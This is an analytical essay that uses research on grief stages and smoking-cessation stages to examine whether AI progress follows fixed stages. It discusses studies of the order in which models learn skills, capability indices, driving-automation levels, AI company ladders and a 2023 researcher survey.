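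*An examination of stage theory of grief* (Holland and Neimeyer, 2010) studied the same five feelings in a different group, 441 young adults bereaved by natural causes and 173 bereaved by violence. It found only limited support for the stages. Participants approaching the second anniversary of the death tended to be more distressed and less accepting, which doesn't fit a steady movement towards acceptance. Whether participants had made sense of the loss predicted their feelings much better than the time since the death did. FORRT's *An Empirical Examination of the Stage Theory of Grief*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 2007 study and its outcome as mixed.

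### How an average can go through stages that nobody does

In an invented example, a researcher interviews four widowed people at one, four and seven months after their loss, each time asking them to rate three feelings from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the scores in the order of the interviews.

| Person | Disbelief | Yearning | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 5, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Karim | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 5, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
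| June | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 5 |
| Tom | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
| Average | 2, 1, 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 1 | 1.5, 1, 2 |

On average, disbelief peaks at one month, yearning at four months and depression at seven, the order a stage theory might predict. But Rosa, Karim and June each have only one of the three feelings, and Tom has all three in reverse order. The average still follows the predicted order because Tom's feelings are milder than the others'.

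A counsellor who relied on the averages would wrongly tell Rosa to expect yearning next. She would also be wrong about Tom, who starts with depression and gets to disbelief last. The averages are accurate for the group, even though no one in it followed the average path.

Averages can also hide a sequence that individuals do follow. If everyone went through the same stages at very different speeds, the peaks would blur together and the averages might show no clear order. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to count how many people followed the sequence, and the order of the average peaks in the Yale study doesn't provide that count.

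### Different paths through the same loss

Bonanno, Wortman and colleagues (2002), in *Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief*, counted how many people followed each path, though for depression rather than for the five feelings. They used a survey of 1,532 married people in the Detroit area, interviewed in 1987 and 1988. The survey team invited participants whose spouse later died to further interviews six and eighteen months after the death. The 205 people who completed both had given their first interview, on average, about three years before the death, so the researchers knew who had already been depressed.

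| Path | Before the loss | At 6 months | At 18 months | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Low | Low | Low | 45.9% |
| Chronic grief | Low | Raised | Raised | 15.6% |
| Common grief | Low | Raised | Low | 10.7% |
| Depression, then improvement | High | Lower | Lower | 10.2% |
| Chronic depression | High | High | High | 7.8% |
| Other paths | | | | 9.8% |

The averages would have been misleading here as well. Weighted by group size, the depression scores of the five main groups average about 0.0 before the loss, 0.2 at six months and 0.0 at eighteen months, in standard deviations from the mean of the original sample. Average depression therefore rose after the death and went back down, which is the path called common grief, but only 22 of the 205 people followed it.

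In a 1993 survey of researchers and clinicians cited by Bonanno and colleagues, 65% thought that absent grief usually came from denial or inhibition, and 76% believed that grief could be delayed. These beliefs make the expected pattern hard to disprove, because anyone who shows no distress can be assumed to be hiding it or to have it still to come. But only 3.9% of the Detroit participants had low depression at six months and a marked rise by eighteen months. The interviews before the loss also gave no sign that resilient people were colder than others or had worse marriages.

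A defender of the stages could argue that some of the resilient group may have finished the sequence before the first interview after the loss, since Jacobs expected it to take about six months. The resilient group did report some symptoms of grief, such as yearning. But this argument doesn't explain the people with chronic grief, whose depression was still high after eighteen months.

The paths also depend partly on the researchers' choices. Bonanno and colleagues set cut-offs for what counted as high depression or a meaningful change, and acknowledged that these are always somewhat arbitrary. *Beyond normality in the study of bereavement* reanalyzed the same data with a newer statistical method and found four paths, with 66.3% of people on the resilient one. The choice of measure matters even more. NEJM Journal Watch describes a study of 421 widowed people in which 66% were resilient in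 life satisfaction but only 19% in negative emotions, and 8% were resilient on all five measures. It is safer to conclude that people grieve very differently than that there are exactly four or five kinds of griever.

### Does knowing the stage help?

Stroebe, Schut and Boerner (2017) argue in *Cautioning Health-Care Professionals* that the stages of grief don't help anyone design or allocate treatment, or identify people who are at risk. This is a separate objection from inaccuracy, because a stage theory could be wrong in its details and still help a doctor decide who needs help, or what kind. They also argue that the stages can do harm when people who don't go through them conclude that they are grieving wrongly. They want everyone, including bereaved people, to discard the theory.

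Maciejewski and colleagues used their data to suggest that people with strong negative feelings more than six months after a loss might benefit from further evaluation. That advice depends on how long distress usually lasts and doesn't require stages. To apply it, a clinician would still have to know the patient's history, because at eighteen months the Detroit participants with chronic grief were about as depressed as those with chronic depression, who had been depressed before their spouses died.

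Researchers have tested the usefulness of stages more directly with people who are trying to stop smoking. The "stages of change" model, also called the transtheoretical model, has five stages:

- precontemplation, in which the smoker isn't thinking about quitting;
- contemplation, in which she is thinking about it;
- preparation, in which she plans to quit within 30 days;
- action, the first six months after quitting; and
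- maintenance, the time after that.

According to the model, smokers at different stages need different kinds of help. If this is right, a programme should work better when it matches its help to the smoker's stage.

*Stage-based interventions for smoking cessation* (Cahill, Lancaster and Green, 2010) reviewed 41 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants, but only four compared staged and unstaged versions of the same programme. For counselling, smokers quit at the same rate in both versions (ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.22). For self-help materials, the quit rate was slightly lower in the staged version (ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.39). These results show no sign of a benefit from matching the programme to the smoker's stage, but they are too imprecise to rule out a modest one, especially for self-help.

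The other trials had better results for staged programmes, but they don't show that matching help to a smoker's stage caused the improvement. In thirteen trials, smokers who got staged counselling were 24% more likely to quit than those in the control groups. Ordinary counselling also helps people quit, so the benefit may have come from the counselling rather than the matching. Six trials found a 27% advantage for staged self-help over any standard self-help, but the programmes could have differed in other ways too.

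Later reviews haven't settled the matter. Hersi, Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions among adults*, list staged counselling among the methods that work. But they compared methods with usual care or with little or no help, which can't show whether matching the counselling to a smoker's stage matters. El-Sobkey, Fouda and colleagues (2024), in *Transtheoretical Model-based Interventions are Effective in Promoting Healthy Behaviors*, found that programmes using the model helped with exercise and weight, but judged the evidence on smoking inconclusive.

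The best evidence for matching comes from *A match-mismatch test of a stage model of behaviour change*, in which researchers sent smokers letters that either did or didn't suit their stage. Two months later, 44.7% of those who got matched letters had moved forward a stage, compared with 25.8% of the others. This is a large difference, but the main outcome was movement through the model's own stages, so a smoker who started thinking about quitting counted as having moved forward even though she still smoked.

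Smokers also skip stages. *Indexing Quit-Smoking Interest among Norwegian Smokers 2019-2021* reports that 30.6% of daily smokers and 50.9% of occasional smokers surveyed said they hadn't planned their last attempt to quit. West and Sohal found that unplanned attempts had 2.6 times higher odds of lasting at least six months than planned ones, according to *I did not intend to stop*. *Measured, opportunistic, unexpected and naïve quitting* acknowledges that other studies conflict with this, and smokers may forget impulsive attempts that failed within a day. Still, smokers can quit without planning to. Cahill and colleagues concluded that the evidence doesn't support reserving advice for smokers who seem ready to quit.

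### What carries over to AI

A psychologist who suspects that an average is misleading can check the individual records. AI has only one history, but a forecaster can do much the same by tracking models, companies and tasks separately.

If she doesn't, she can make the same mistake as the counsellor in the invented example. Suppose she charts the best result any company has achieved in each kind of work. One company automates its coding in the first year. A second company automates its research the next year, while people still write its code. The chart shows AI moving from coding to research, though neither company made that move. An index that averages many tests can mislead her in the same way if different models produce the gains at different times.

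But a company, unlike a grieving person, may be able to skip a stage by learning from another that has been through it. The second company might have automated its research with methods it learned from the first. In that case, automated research still depended on automated coding, even though the second company never automated its own coding. To find out, the forecaster would need to know how the second company automated its research as well as when.

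A psychologist can test the same child at five and at seven, but an AI company often replaces one model with another that it trained separately. The closest thing to a longitudinal study is to test one model repeatedly during its training. This can show the order in which that model acquires abilities, but companies might reach the corresponding milestones in a different order.

These differences affect some of the five claims in a stage-sequence forecast more than others. Researchers can test whether stages are distinct by following many tasks and checking whether AI takes over each one suddenly or gradually. They can also test whether parts of the order are fixed by checking whether models with a harder ability nearly always have an easier one. Such tests cover only abilities that some models already have, so they provide little evidence about the order of stages that no AI has reached.

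The claim that no stage can be skipped is easier to refute than to confirm. A single company automating research before anyone had automated coding would show that automated coding isn't a prerequisite. If coding were automated first, that would be one case in favour of the claim, but it wouldn't show that every other route was impossible.

Inevitability is the hardest claim to test, because researchers would need to see histories in which people chose differently. If one company stops and its competitors carry on, that doesn't show what would happen if they all stopped.

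Forecasters can test their predictions of when clearly defined milestones will occur. But there are no past cases to show how widely the time between, say, automated research and superintelligence varies. The studies of infants could give a range of ages for walking because hundreds of babies had already learned to walk.

Forecasters could also test whether stages are useful, as the smoking researchers did. They could make two sets of forecasts for the same milestones, one using the current stage and the other using only trends in what AI can do, and compare the errors once the forecast dates have passed. If both sets were equally accurate, knowing the stage would not have improved the forecasts.

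## Prerequisites among AI capabilities

One AI capability may come before another because the later one includes it, because the later one needs it in practice, or only because developers happened to reach it first. Forecasters can rely on some of these orders much more than others.

### Why one ability comes first

A logical prerequisite is an ability that is part of a later one. An AI that can do all of a company's coding can, by definition, fix the company's bugs, so it can't learn to do so afterwards. This is one of Brainerd's measurement sequences, so the order is certain but uninformative.

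A practical prerequisite provides something the later step needs, so a substitute might provide it instead. AI research needs a lot of code. An Automated Coder could write it, but so could human programmers, and a company with enough of them could automate the choice of experiments before it automated coding. Automated coding would then be a prerequisite only for companies that can't hire enough programmers or can't wait for them.

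In other sequences, one capability tends to come before another without being a prerequisite for it. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the best Go players in 2016, but AlphaGo, the Go program, didn't need to know how to play chess. Such an order can hold for a long time and then stop holding when circumstances change, including what AI companies decide to work on.

These cases look identical in a list of past dates. To tell them apart, a forecaster has to ask what would stop the later ability from arriving without the earlier one.

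### Counting the possible orders

Leaving out ties, five milestones can arrive in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. Each prerequisite rules some of them out. Take these invented milestones:

- coding: AI does all of an AI company's coding;
- judgement: AI chooses experiments as well as the best researchers do;
- research: AI does all AI research, including the coding and the choice of experiments;
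- chores: robots can do all household chores; and
- manual work: robots can do all manual work, including household chores.

By definition, research can't come before coding or judgement, and manual work can't come before chores.

| Prerequisites applied | Orders left |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| Coding before research | 60 |
| Judgement before research as well | 40 |
| Chores before manual work as well | 20 |

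Coding comes before research in 60 of the 120 orders. If judgement must also come before research, research must be the last of the three, which leaves 40 orders. The rule about chores halves that to 20.

Mathematicians call the result a partial order. It fixes the order of three of the ten possible pairs of milestones and leaves the other seven open. Even so, the first milestone to arrive must be coding, judgement or chores, and the last must be research or manual work.

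A forecaster who predicts coding, judgement, research, chores and manual work, in that order, has picked one of 20 orders that fit the prerequisites equally well. She may have good reasons for her choice, such as faster recent progress in coding than in robotics. Such evidence about speed can make her order more likely without ruling out the other 19. She should present as fixed only the parts of the order that her prerequisites imply.

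Adding a doubtful prerequisite can easily make a forecast look more precise. If the forecaster also assumed that coding must come before judgement, only 10 orders would be left. But human programmers could write the code while AI learns to choose experiments, so this assumption may be wrong. The number of remaining orders doesn't show whether half of the orders excluded at that step could still happen or none could.

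### The order in which language models learn

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models acquire skills in an order that fits the skills' prerequisites during pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. The paper's "implicit curriculum hypothesis" is that models acquire skills in a stable order, with combined skills after their parts, even though nobody has arranged the text to teach skills in sequence.

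The researchers wrote 91 tasks. The 53 simple ones include copying a string, making a noun plural, translating a word and naming a country's capital. Most of the 38 composite tasks chain simple ones together. For example, one requires a model to turn "run" into "RUNNING", and another to translate "hola" into English and spell the answer backwards. Because the researchers built these chains, they knew which simple tasks each one contained.

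They gave the tasks to models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The study is longitudinal because the researchers tested about 20 copies of each model that its developers had saved during training, covering up to the first trillion tokens, or pieces of text.

A task's emergence time is the first point in training at which the model's score on it passes a threshold, which was 80% in the main analysis. The hypothesis then makes a prediction for every composite task:

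emergence time of each part ≤ emergence time of the whole

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three, so the violation rate was 29%. Because ties count as successes, some of the 54 may be cases in which a model learned a part and the whole at about the same time.

A model may learn a composite task before one of its parts because, as Liu and colleagues stress, the dependencies are in the design of the tasks, and the model may not solve them the way the designers intended. They cite work by Khandelwal and Pavlick, who found that models sometimes go through the steps of a composite task and sometimes get to the answer directly, as children can with memorised multiplication tables. Differences between the tests may also help explain the three strongest violations, all of which involved picking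 out a first letter. The separate test of that skill used whole sentences, while the composite tasks used single words or short names, which may have been easier.

An earlier skill can also help without being necessary. Mayee Chen and colleagues, whose work the paper builds on, link two skills whenever training on one reduces the data needed to learn the other. A developer with plenty of data could skip the first skill and use more data to learn the second.

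#### How well the models agreed

The order was fairly consistent from one model to another. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If two models learned five tasks in the same order except that two pairs of neighbours had swapped places, the correlation would be:

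1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.8

The 4 is the sum of the squared differences in rank, since four tasks have each moved by one place.

Across 45 pairs of models, the correlations between the orders in which the models learned skills ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and other complex reasoning came late. Amber was trained mostly on natural language and Crystal with a focus on code, yet their orders had a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that the order doesn't depend entirely on one developer's choice of training data.

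The correlation depends on how emergence is defined. The researchers also tried a relative threshold, counting a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score. The mean correlation then fell to about 0.5, and for one pair of models it was only 0.08. An invented example shows how this can happen. The last two columns give the number of training tokens, in billions.

| Model and task | Best score | Reaches half its best | Reaches 80% |
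|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, plurals | 95% | 100 | 150 |
| Strong model, translation | 95% | 300 | 400 |
| Weak model, plurals | 90% | 200 | 350 |
| Weak model, translation | 4% | 50 | Never |

With a fixed threshold of 80%, both models learn plurals first. With the relative threshold, the weak model appears to learn translation first, because it reaches half of its best translation score when it gets only 2% of translations right. Liu and colleagues say this probably explains the drop, and their explanation is convincing for weak models.

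However, a fixed threshold can create agreement. Two models might start improving on a set of tasks in different orders and still reach 80% in the same order, because some tasks are harder for both. Tasks that a model never mastered also tie for last place. The high correlations are therefore much stronger evidence about the order in which skills become usable than about the order in which models begin to learn them. The order in which skills become usable is more useful for forecasting, since a milestone such as the Automated Coder requires an AI that can do the job.

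Simple tasks were less helpful than other composite tasks for predicting when a model would learn a given composite task. The researchers predicted each composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks that produced similar activity inside the model. Their predictions were off by about 11 percentage points on average when they could use other composite tasks, and by about 24 points when they could use only simple ones. If larger skills behave in the same way, a forecaster who knew exactly when AI would master coding and choosing experiments could still be far off about when it would combine them.

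The study can't show whether they do. Its largest model is tiny compared with the leading models of 2026, and a person could do many of the test tasks in seconds. The study also covers only pretraining. Companies then train their models further, often by rewarding them for success at work the companies choose, such as programming. That choice might change the order in which capabilities appear when a model learns from general text.

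### When AI passes the harder test first

Forecasters sometimes fill the gaps in a sequence with the order in which people learn. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and researchers have since found similar reversals of the human learning order in models that process both pictures and text.

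*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 230 such models on 12 abilities, using 1,503 questions, and assigned the abilities to Piaget's stages. In one test of object permanence, a ball disappeared under one of several cups, the cups were shuffled, and the model had to identify where the ball was.

| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
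| Object permanence | Sensorimotor | 88% | 53% | 57% |
| Perspective-taking | Concrete operational | 92% | 43% | 55% |
| Mechanical reasoning | Formal operational | 88% | 78% | 85% |
| Tool use | Formal operational | 92% | 97% | 98% |

Making the models larger didn't close the gap. Performance on seven of the nine earlier-stage abilities improved less with size than performance on the later-stage abilities, and larger models were worse at perspective-taking.

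Li and colleagues also found that scores on several early abilities correlated only weakly with scores on later ones. They concluded that the early abilities don't support the later ones in models as they do in children. The individual scores are better evidence for this than the correlations. If a model gets 97% on tool use and 53% on object permanence, passing the first test can't require doing well on the second. The correlations are harder to interpret, because scores on most of the 12 abilities predicted how well models performed on other public tests.

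The individual scores may also not reflect the abilities being tested. The researchers paired 45 of their questions with altered versions that looked similar but had the opposite answer. Many models did well on one version and badly on the other, which suggests they were relying on familiar patterns. If models also use such shortcuts to pass the advanced tests, they may not have the advanced abilities, and the reversal would be smaller than it looks.

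The pattern continued in newer models. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* used the same questions in 2025, with scores adjusted so that guessing earns zero. Seed-1.6 scored 95.5 for tool use and 16.7 for perspective-taking. GPT-5 did much better than other models but was still worse than people at perspective-taking.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) contains 388 visual puzzles that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle. Adults scored 94.1%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, below six-year-olds. Yet Gemini 3 Pro gets 92.8% on a test of college-level questions with pictures. The order of difficulty also differed between models. Gemini was far ahead of GPT-5.2 overall, but it connected 13.2% of the lines correctly, while GPT-5.2 connected 31.6%.

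Something similar happens with theory of mind, the understanding of what other people think, want and feel. In *CogToM* (2026), many models came close to human performance on hidden emotions, which children understand late, but failed the simplest tests of what someone likes.

These weaknesses can shrink quickly. By June 2026, the leaderboard site LLM Stats listed Kimi K2.6, a model anyone can download, at 68.5% on BabyVision. Forecasters would have been wrong to treat the missing skills as a permanent barrier, or to expect AI to acquire them before it could answer college-level questions.

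AI may differ from children largely because it has substitutes for some of the prerequisites children need. A baby has to learn about objects by watching and handling them, while a model can read billions of sentences about them. Chen and colleagues think that models use their knowledge of language to compensate for poor vision. Seeing well may be a practical prerequisite for much of what a child learns later, but a model can use text instead.

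Humans and models acquire skills in a similar order in some subjects. Mishra, Poesia and Goodman, whom Liu and colleagues cite, found that models acquired mathematical skills in an order that correlated with the school curriculum, even though the training data came in random order. Many mathematical skills build on one another, so children and models may face the same prerequisites. The human order is a better guide to the model order within a subject like this than across subjects.

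Even the order in which AI models acquire abilities is difficult to measure. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) tracked vision models during training and counted an ability as having emerged once it had made 80% of its eventual gain. Judging which of two things is closer emerged after 4.6% of training, intuitive physics after 8.7%, tracking motion after 17.4% and picking out objects after 69.8%. But the threshold is relative to each ability's own gain, and the researchers warn that the order partly reflects each test's difficulty and scoring.

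### One scale for models and tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) orders abilities in another way, by putting models and benchmarks (standardised tests) on the same scale. It is produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Most models have been tested on only some of these, so the index links their results through models that have been tested on several. A school could compare pupils who sat different exams in much the same way, if enough other pupils had sat both.

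Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI chose the scale arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and placed everything else relative to them.

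The ARC-AGI benchmark consists of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems that a model has to solve by writing code. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

If the pass mark is 30%, the formula implies that models pass WeirdML first, at an ECI of about 135, and ARC-AGI at about 141. If the pass mark is 70%, they pass ARC-AGI first, at about 149, and WeirdML at about 156. So even with a single scale and exact numbers, which benchmark AI masters first depends on the score that counts as mastery.

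#### How much one number captures

A single number captures much of the variation between models, but not all of it. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one general component accounted for about half of the variance in benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the index, found that the method explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

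Epoch AI also reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The correlation is nearly as high for benchmarks in different fields (0.68) as for those in the same field (0.79). Some of this correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, since a much newer model beats an old one at almost everything. Children's shoe size and their skill at classifying objects were highly correlated for much the same reason, since both increase with age.

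Some of the remaining variation is systematic. Epoch AI found a weaker second component that separated models good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models good at vision and advanced maths. A colleague recognised the first group as Anthropic's Claude models, so the component is called "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues likewise found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. Two companies whose models score equally on overall capability could therefore reach a coding milestone at different times.

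*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark predicted the answers somewhat better than a general factor alone. The paper also found that larger models can do better than smaller ones on one benchmark but worse on another.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Scores would look about the same in both worlds, though Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one. The difference matters for forecasting the order in which abilities appear, because developers in a contingent world could change that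 order by changing which ones they fund.

#### Difficulty without stages

The index ranks benchmarks by difficulty, as Guttman's method ranks test questions, but doing well on a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily require the skills tested by an easier one. A model might do well on a difficult maths test without being able to read a map. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low overall score while being very capable in its own field. Such a model could reach a milestone in that field long before forecasters would expect from its ECI.

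The scale also has no boundaries. Expected scores rise smoothly with capability, including at 140 and 150, so a forecaster who calls everything above 150 a new stage could equally well have chosen 147.

A sudden change in the speed of progress is not enough to mark a new stage. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that scores on three of four measures, including the ECI, began rising faster around the time that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, arrived in 2024. To call this a new stage, a forecaster would need separate evidence that reasoning models differ in kind from earlier ones. It's also unclear whether the change was sudden. The three measures were best described by two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. But several smoothly accelerating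 curves predicted later scores almost as well on individual measures, and the fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

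## Levels and milestone lists compared with what happened

People often read a numbered list as a schedule. If an engineer sorts machines into levels 0 to 5, readers tend to assume that the levels will arrive in order, even if the numbers only show how much of the work the machine does. Three such lists can now be compared with what happened: the levels of driving automation, the levels AI companies use to track progress, and a set of milestones that AI researchers put dates on in 2023.

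### Driving automation

SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) is a two-page summary of a standard that the engineering association issued that January. The US road-safety regulator published five levels of its own in 2013 but switched to SAE's six in 2016. Most people who write about self-driving cars now use SAE's levels. A car's level depends on who steers, who watches the road and who takes over if something goes wrong.

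| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over in trouble | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Some conditions |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Some conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Driver, when asked | Some conditions |
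| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Some conditions |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

SAE International wrote that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction" and that one car can operate at different levels, depending on which feature the driver has switched on. But the same summary also refers to "categorical distinctions for a step-wise progression through the levels", which a reader could easily take to mean that the industry would move through them one at a time.

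Carmakers followed the sequence at first, selling level-1 features such as adaptive cruise control for years before combining them into level-2 systems, which are now common. The next levels arrived out of order. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. They count as level 4 because nobody in the car has to be ready to take over, but the service covers only certain areas. The first car with government approval for level 3 was a Honda that went on lease in Japan five months later, and Honda made only about 100 of them. Mercedes-Benz began selling a level-3 system in Germany in 2022, but replaced it with a level-2 system in its updated S-Class in 2026.

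By late 2026 level 3 was still rare, while level 4 was growing quickly. Waymo's driverless service had reached 14 cities by September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In October the company opened it to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). According to state data, California had 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, although nearly half the miles Waymo drove there were without a passenger (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Waymo still has to add territory piece by piece, so its taxis haven't reached level 5.

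Level 3 was easy to skip, and is not a practical prerequisite for level 4, because it has a problem that level 4 avoids. A level-3 driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the car asks, perhaps within seconds. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had given up on features that relied on the driver to take over, after test users napped and put on make-up behind the wheel. A level-4 car has to handle emergencies by itself, which is hard, but its engineers don't have to find a way to get an inattentive person to take over.

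The SAE level numbers don't measure difficulty either. Levels 1 to 4 cover only some driving conditions, and SAE International lists low-speed traffic jams and closed campuses as examples. A slow level-4 campus shuttle may be easier to build than a good level-2 system for every motorway in the country.

Part of the order is certain by definition. A level-5 car can do everything a level-4 car can, so level 5 can't arrive before level 4. But a forecaster who read the 2014 list as a timetable would have wrongly expected level-3 cars to be common before driverless taxis.

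### The ladders of AI companies

OpenAI's ladder of chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations has matched events better so far. In July 2024 the company told staff it was on the first level and close to the second. The dates below are for early examples from OpenAI.

| Level | Meaning | Early example | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | AI that can hold a conversation | ChatGPT | November 2022 |
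| Reasoners | AI that solves problems as well as people do | o1 | September 2024 |
| Agents | AI that can take actions | Operator | January 2025 |
| Innovators | AI that can help with invention | A model that resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture | May 2026 |
| Organisations | AI that can do the work of an organisation | No clear example | |

According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the unit distance conjecture was the first fairly famous problem that a language model resolved. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

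Anthropic's Claude then helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November and, in a statement on his website, credited it to himself "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. This year's results make it hard to deny that AI can help with invention.

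The first four levels arrived in order, but this is weak evidence that the order was fixed. OpenAI drew up the list when it already had a chatbot and was about to release a reasoner. It also decided what to build next, and a company that works through its own list in order will tend to confirm that order.

The result also depends on what counts as an innovator. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was helping biologists by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If AlphaFold counts, the fourth level came before the first. OpenAI could reply that it meant general-purpose AI, which would exclude AlphaFold and keep the levels in order.

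Reliability is a harder test, because releasing something called an agent doesn't show that it can act dependably. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the toughest maths problems but struggle to plan a wedding. It would then have reached the fourth level without finishing the third. The published ladder doesn't give a pass mark for either level, so it can't be used to tell whether that has happened.

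Google DeepMind's scheme does have pass marks. Morris and colleagues proposed it in *Levels of AGI* (2023) as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, much as the driving levels do for cars. Above level 0, which is no AI, they defined five levels of performance:

- emerging: as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better;
- competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult;
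- expert: at least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults;
- virtuoso: at least at the 99th percentile; and
- superhuman: better than everyone.

"Levels of AGI" (2023) rated narrow and general AI separately. It classed AlphaFold as superhuman at its narrow task, but ChatGPT as only "emerging" as a general AI.

For a single task, these levels must come in order, since a system can't outperform 99% of people without outperforming half of them. That makes them another measurement sequence, and we can't tell from the order how long each level will last. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, went from random moves to superhuman chess within hours of training, so it spent little time at the "competent" level.

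The order in which models master different tasks isn't fixed and can change quickly, as mathematics shows. Morris and colleagues gave mathematics as an example of an ability that was still only emerging in language models. Three years later it was among their greatest strengths. A forecaster who expected models to become competent at most things before they became superhuman at anything difficult would have been surprised. In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed comparing models with people on ten separate abilities, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. The resulting profile of each model describes such uneven progress better than a single level does.

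### What AI researchers expected in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey that gave 2047 and 2116 as dates for human-level AI. The survey is a fairer test than OpenAI's levels of whether experts can predict an order, because most respondents could not influence when the milestones arrived, while OpenAI could influence the timing of its own levels.

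In October 2023 the researchers invited people who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The questions covered 39 tasks, four occupations and two descriptions of human-level AI. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the lab chose to.

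Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and used the year in which the average reached 50% as the milestone's date. For instance, if three people put the chance of a milestone by 2030 at 20%, 50% and 80%, its date would be 2030.

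The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked. People asked for a number of years expected AI to outperform humans at every task in 17 years, while those asked for probabilities over fixed periods expected it in 34. Combining the two sets of answers averages out the difference, but a gap that large makes the individual dates hard to trust.

The order of the dates has a different weakness. Each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks, so no one ordered the whole list. Like the average course of grief, the sequence describes the group and may not match what any one person believed.

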